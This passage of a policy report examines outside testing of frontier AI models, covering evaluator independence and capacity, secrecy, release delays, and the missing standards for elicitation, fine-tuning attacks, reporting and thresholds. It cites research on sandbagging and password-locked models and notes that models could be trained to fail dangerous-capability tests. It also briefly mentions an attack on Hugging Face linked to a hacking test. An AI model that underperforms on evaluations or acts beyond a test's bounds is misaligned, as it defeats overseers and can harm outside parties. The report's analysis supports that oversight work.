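Mandatory checks could still fail if the law doesn't specify what evaluators may do. For example, an evaluator assigned by the state might ask whether the company has tested a fine-tuned version of its model. To learn what dangerous capabilities fine-tuning could add, the evaluator would also need the right to make such a version or have one made.

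#### Voluntary or federal testing

The White House prefers to invite companies to take part in tests. It has also obtained a pledge from companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Voluntary testing is quick to set up and easy to change, and companies may share more with a tester that can't punish them.

In Congress, a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced it. Newsweek notes that the draft, as written, could conflict with some of California's proposed testing rules.

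A single national rule has advantages. Developers sell the same model in every state, so separate tests for California, New York and Illinois would waste the time of scarce evaluators. Federal agencies also have information about weapons and cyberattacks that state officials don't. But these advantages justify blocking state laws only if Congress replaces those laws with a federal testing requirement. If Congress blocked them without a replacement, companies could refuse every outside test in the United States.

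### Are the evaluators independent?

Most evaluators depend on the companies for access, and some depend on them for money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to the report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it an assessor, but Goodfire turned the offer down.

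Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent even though it avoids company money. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects to Anthropic's comparison of METR with bank supervisors, because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

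METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies influenced how it designed the exercise, including an option for companies to leave silently. METR also says the public shouldn't treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block some of its conclusions. OpenAI didn't use that right to change the conclusions.

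Having the state assign evaluators, as AB 1 proposes, would address the most obvious conflict of interest, because a company couldn't replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. Social ties would remain, because the field is small and people change jobs within it. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that would enforce AB 1's emergency orders, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

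### Are there enough evaluators?

Suppose ten companies each release four major models a year, and each model needs a 20-day evaluation in each of four areas of risk. That makes 160 evaluations, or 3,200 days of work for one team. If a team can work 220 days a year, the job takes about 15 teams. If each team has six people, as METR's does at Anthropic, that is 90 people.

Ninety people isn't many for an industry of this size, but each team needs expertise in both frontier models and a subject such as virology or hacking, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Money may be less of a problem, at least for the best-known evaluators, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026.

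If a law required checks on developers' tests before enough people had the skills to do them, the checks could look thorough but find little. A California bill sponsored by the group Fathom tries to address this by having a state commission set standards for AI auditors and register them, according to a California Assembly analysis. The commission could also suspend an auditor's registration. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

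### Can evaluators publish what they find?

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Details of a jailbreak could help attackers, and details of training methods could help competitors. Secrets can also leak from an evaluator. METR reports two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from a leak, METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers working on them, who use code names.

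But secrecy can leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on the removed evidence.

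A sensible solution is to give the full report to someone with the power to act on it. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the same organisation. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the full audit report. Evaluators assigned by the state could likewise report to a public office without publishing anything useful to attackers.

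### Would mandatory checks delay releases?

A company that has to wait for an outside test will release its models later. If the test takes the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests and starts only when the model is finished, the delay is about four weeks. The delay also hurts the public, because a model that is good at finding software flaws also helps people fix them.

Embedded evaluators can avoid much of this delay by working alongside the company's own testers while a model is in training. They already know the systems when the model is finished, so they can spend their time on new results. AB 1's requirement for an assessment before internal use may be more disruptive, since employees often want to use a new model as soon as it works. But AI that fully automates AI research, the main future concern in the Carnegie report, would first become dangerous when employees start using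 it.

Checks can also save time. If an outside evaluator had spotted the impossible tasks in OpenAI's hacking test beforehand, the company might have avoided the attack on Hugging Face and the two-week pause in training that followed.

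## Can these tests be standardised?

These tests have been only partly standardised so far. Government institutes have agreed on good practice for simple automated tests, and researchers have proposed rules for reporting results. There is no agreement on which dangerous tasks to use, how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities, or what result should trigger stronger safeguards. Tests that involve fine-tuning are the least standardised.

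### What the laws expect

The EU's AI Act calls for tests that use "standardised protocols and tools". California's SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

Most of those standards don't exist yet. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST requested comments on a draft guide. The request, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". A separate NIST report lists testing methods and metrics among the areas that urgently need standards.

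In the EU, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. Until such a standard exists for the most capable models, companies can rely on the Code of Practice. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, started with the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

According to a recital in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code's safety rules, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same ground. The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its use and development of AI, so a company could follow it without ever testing whether a model helps with weapons.

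### Four things a standard could fix

Suppose testers give a model 40 practice computers to break into. A standard could specify:

- the tasks, so that every model faces the same 40 computers
- the effort, such as how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has and whether the testers fine-tune it
- the reporting, so that readers learn how the testers got the score
- the threshold, such as requiring stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 50%.

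Agreeing on only some of these may achieve little. If the model has a 20% chance of breaking into each computer on each attempt, its average score is 20%. If the testers give it ten attempts at each computer and count any success, its expected score is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Both figures correctly describe the same model on the same tasks, but only the second is above the threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind give models different numbers of attempts in cyber tests. Even when the total time is fixed, testers can divide it differently. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google reported both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours for its tests of AI research ability. Each adds up to about 32 hours, but short runs give a model more fresh starts and long ones give it more time to finish a difficult task.

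### Guidance from government and industry

NIST's AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It develops guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* explains. Besides the draft on automated tests, which the agency numbers AI 800-2, NIST has issued three other drafts that bear on dangerous-capability testing:

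- NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of a guide for developers, with appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks.
- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a general method for designing evaluations. The public could comment until 6 October.
- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on uplift studies for comment on 24 November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) Comments close on 22 February 2027.

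The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is doing similar work. In October it set out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It hopes the work will later inform formal technical standards but says it isn't trying to impose requirements.

Developers also share practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. SB 53 refers to industry-consensus best practices, which gives this kind of work some legal relevance. The Forum's members know the most about testing frontier models, but they would also have to follow any demanding practice they agreed on.

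#### The international network's guide

The most detailed agreement between governments comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members come from nine countries and the EU. It completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July.

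NAAIMES recommends scoring every model's answers by the same rules but allows testers to prompt each model differently when measuring the most it can do. One model may need detailed instructions that confuse another. If both get the same prompt, the test partly measures which model the prompt suits better.

Testers who adjust their prompts can end up tailoring them to particular questions, which makes the score too high. NAAIMES therefore suggests splitting the questions into three groups: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% that testers don't look at until the final run. With 200 questions, the reported score would come from only 40 to 60 of them, so it would be less precise. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says a very large set wouldn't need so large a share for adjustment.

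The guide covers only automatically graded tests, mostly question-and-answer tests. It leaves out red-teaming, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and most of the problems specific to testing agents. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons relied mainly on evidence from exercises with people, so the guide would have covered little of that evidence. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

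#### Uplift studies

Uplift studies are harder to standardise because the result depends on the comparison group as well as the model. If people in that group can use last year's chatbot, a new model will seem to add less than if they have only a library. Because SB 53 doesn't count other AI models as public sources, a study that gives the comparison group an AI-assisted search engine could understate the uplift that matters under that law.

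Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems of running such studies. The solutions they describe include standard task libraries, conventions for comparison groups, and numbered versions of testing systems. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, propose a common framework that borrows from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Both papers came out before NIST's draft. Counting NIST, three groups have worked on the problem within a year, but no uplift standard is in force.

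### Standards for reporting results

It is easier to agree on what developers should report than on which tests they should run. STREAM, a voluntary standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers how developers report tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities in system cards, but it doesn't prescribe the tests. It calls for details of the test, how the developer elicited the model's abilities, how the model scored, and how people did on the same tasks. A reader can then judge whether the results support the developer's conclusion.

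NAAIMES's guide to automated tests makes many of the same points. It recommends that testers record the exact model version, the settings they tried and rejected, and whether safeguards were on. If testers tried to get past the safeguards, the guide recommends that they record how they tried and what happened.

California's law requires much less. A developer could publish the summary "the model scored 20% on our cyber test, below our threshold" without mentioning that the model had only one attempt at each task. If the developer followed either set of recommendations, readers would know about the single attempt and could ask how the model would have scored with ten.

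Better reporting makes a test's weaknesses visible but doesn't fix them. Reports also have to leave out some details of dangerous tasks. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive material, such as weapons and cyber datasets or information about jailbreaks. Most of what a reader needs to interpret a score, such as the number of attempts or the state of the safeguards, would still be public.

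### Why there is no common threshold

Each company still decides where its thresholds lie, even under the EU's Code.

A common threshold expressed as a score would require agreement on tasks and effort, as the example of the 40 computers shows. A threshold described in words avoids that problem but leaves more room for judgement. Two companies could agree to restrict any model that gives "meaningful help" to a novice and still disagree about whether a particular model does.

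A threshold also reflects how much risk people are willing to accept, which testers can't measure. Some people would restrict a model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in a million, and others would tolerate that risk for better medicine. Under California's November recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards, which would give elected officials part of that decision.

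### What happened when institutes tested together

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the international network has published three joint testing exercises. The third, in 2025, included tests of hacking ability, which *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes in detail.

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and Intercode has 79 generally easier ones. The institutes all began with the same tools, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then changed different settings to see what effect they had.

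The main analysis compares settings rather than laboratories. Its statistical model accounts for the tasks, prompts, tools, token limits and temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), but has no term for the institute that ran the test. It therefore gives no direct measure of how much the three laboratories disagreed. The best guide is how far the scores moved when the settings changed. For example, the institutes compared their standard prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included an example:

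| Model and tasks | Standard prompt | Step-by-step prompt with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Model E, Intercode | 67.5% | 62.8% |
| Model F, Intercode | 56.5% | 50.8% |
| Model E, Cybench | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Model F, Cybench | 8.2% | 7.7% |

If two laboratories had each chosen one of these prompts, and one had tested Model E on Intercode while the other tested Model F, Model E's lead could have been from 6 to 17 points. Some of that variation may be due to chance, since the full analysis found no significant effect from changing the prompt.

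The choice of tasks mattered far more. Model E solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks and a tenth of the Cybench ones. Two laboratories could use the same settings and still reach very different conclusions about a model if they chose different tasks.

Laboratories that made only one attempt at each task would also disagree by chance. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. Repeating each task made the overall success rate more certain up to about five attempts, but going from five to ten added little.

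An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts found problems with the tests. In about half the runs, the model tried to open a file that was missing, corrupted or in the wrong format. Failures to reach the internet occurred in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks but in very few easy ones, so some tasks may have looked hard because of the setup.

The exercise also had fewer independent testers than the network has members. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the cyber results but didn't run those tests. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. For the third exercise, Kenya built tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. There is no record that it ran a model, so we can't tell from its contribution whether it could have repeated the evaluation by itself.

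Smaller groups of governments also test together. UK AISI and the American centre jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Such assessments are quicker to arrange, but a method that two institutes agree on isn't an international standard.

### How much fine-tuning is enough?

Fine-tuning tests have no agreed attacker budget, skill level or stopping rule. Under the EU's Code, how much fine-tuning to test depends on which attackers each provider has in mind. NAAIMES defines elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after it has been trained", which could include fine-tuning, but its detailed advice is about prompts, settings and safeguards.

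Researchers have had to choose their own limits. They express them in different units, partly because they were trying to find out different things:

| Study | What the testers tried to do | Effort or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Recover biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove | At most 16 training steps in nine of the attacks |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Teach a model biology that was missing from its training data | Up to 10,000 training steps |
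| Wallace and colleagues | Make gpt-oss as dangerous as a capable attacker could | An attacker with at least $1 million for computing |
| Taylor and colleagues | Restore the performance of sandbagging models | One correct example from the test |
| Hossain and colleagues | Find the most harmful version of a model | Many settings, with at most a 10% fall in general ability |

These measures can't easily be converted into one another. A training step is one adjustment of the weights, and its effect depends on the data and on how large an adjustment the testers allow. A thousand steps on poor data may achieve less than ten on good data. Budgets in dollars are easier to compare, but the same amount buys more computing each year and doesn't reflect the skill of the people spending it.

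#### When can testers stop?

A score can level off well below what the model can do, so testers who stop when more work no longer improves it may stop too early. Scores often levelled off this way when Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on a weaker model's examples.

In the joint cyber test, the models gained little on either set of tasks from using more than about a million tokens. Model E hit the 2.5 million token limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, but doubling the limit barely helped because the model was spending the tokens on approaches that weren't working. This result applies to two models with fairly simple software. NAAIMES cites a UK blog post on other cyber tests in which success rates were higher with larger token budgets.

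UK AISI has also released a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. Testers can use it to estimate that a fine-tuned model succeeds about 30% of the time, but not to answer the harder question of whether different training data would have produced a model that succeeds 60% of the time.

#### What this means for regulators

Suppose two companies sign the EU's Code and publish the weights of similar models. One fine-tunes its model for a day on a single machine, because its risk scenario involves a skilled hobbyist. The other gives a team of biologists a month and a large computing budget, because its scenario involves a wealthy group. Each can argue that its test matched the attacker in its scenario.

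A regulator could object that the first company's scenario leaves out likely attackers, and that objection would be strong for open-weight models. But the regulator couldn't point to a published figure that the company had failed to meet. In California, the company could also truthfully describe its approach as one day of fine-tuning and comply with the law.

To make a test of weapons knowledge repeatable, a public standard would have to specify the training data as well as the number of training steps, and anyone could then use that data to train a dangerous model. The *TamperBench* toolkit largely avoids this problem because it mainly tests whether safeguards survive modification, but it doesn't measure how much dangerous ability an attacker could add.

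### The case for common tests

The public can't easily compare models when every company chooses its own tests. If one developer reports 40% on a private biology test and another reports 60% on a different one, the second model may be more dangerous, or its test may be easier. A common test would help customers and governments compare models, and help rival developers judge whether a new open-weight model adds to what people can already download.

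Common tests would also make laws easier to enforce. An official can easily check whether a company ran a named test, but would struggle to show that the company's own choice of tests was inadequate when the company employs most of the people who could judge that choice.

Shared standards could also save work. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns that companies could face overlapping and confusing evaluations if every government develops its own standard. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have all set up AI institutes since the network began.

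### Objections and replies

#### Tests go out of date

Writing a formal standard can take years, but a test can become too easy within months. If a law still requires the test after that, complying with it mostly produces paperwork.

The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If Anthropic released models about ten weeks apart, as it did with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, it would release about ten more before the first review.

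One reply is to standardise the process and let the tasks change. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft takes this approach by giving organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Rules about separating practice questions from final ones, or recording failed attempts, remain useful after a model masters a particular test.

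This reply is persuasive for process and reporting, but it makes results somewhat harder to compare. When the international network moved from testing conversations to testing agents, the highest safety pass rates fell from about 99% to between 60% and 70%. UK AISI treats this only as a possible sign that agents are harder to make safe, because the models, topics and amount of data had also changed. Numbered versions of a test would help, since testers could run an older model on the new version and see how much of the difference comes from the test.

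A company can also follow a good testing process but use easy tasks. It could keep perfect records and repeat every run ten times, yet ask questions that no weapons-maker would need answered. A process standard works only if someone with relevant expertise checks the tasks.

#### Developers may train to the test

Developers have an incentive to score high on benchmarks that measure something useful, but they may have an incentive to score low on dangerous-capability tests, because a high score can mean delay and expensive safeguards. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. This could also happen unintentionally, since training a model to refuse questions like those in a well-known test would have much the same effect.

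Keeping the questions secret helps. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST provides. But when an outside evaluator tests a closed model on the company's servers, the questions pass through the company's systems. To address this, the Code forbids signatories to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing the questions and answers without permission.

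If tests are secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions are relevant or correctly graded, so they have to trust the organisation that holds the tests. Faults like the missing files in the joint exercise could also go unnoticed for longer.

#### Some tasks are too dangerous to publish

A realistic test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain information that would help someone make one. Public standards therefore tend to cover safer, less realistic tasks, while companies and governments keep the most informative tests private.

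Government institutes could hold the dangerous tasks privately and publish the method and results. CEPA notes that national institutes are better placed to do this than private evaluators because they can access security information that companies lack. But for the test to become international, the institutes would have to trust one another with the tasks, and governments seldom share weapons details with every member of a network.

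#### Countries have different interests

Standards can also serve national and commercial interests. CAISI's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". In February 2026, NIST (2026) said CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the international network.

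American guidance can still be useful. The network based its own guide on NIST's draft, and the joint cyber exercise used American software to run Cybench. But signatories of the EU's Code may be able to rely on international standards, so a lenient standard could weaken testing in Europe as well. Decisions about how much fine-tuning a test should include would then affect safety in Europe, even if European regulators had little say in them.
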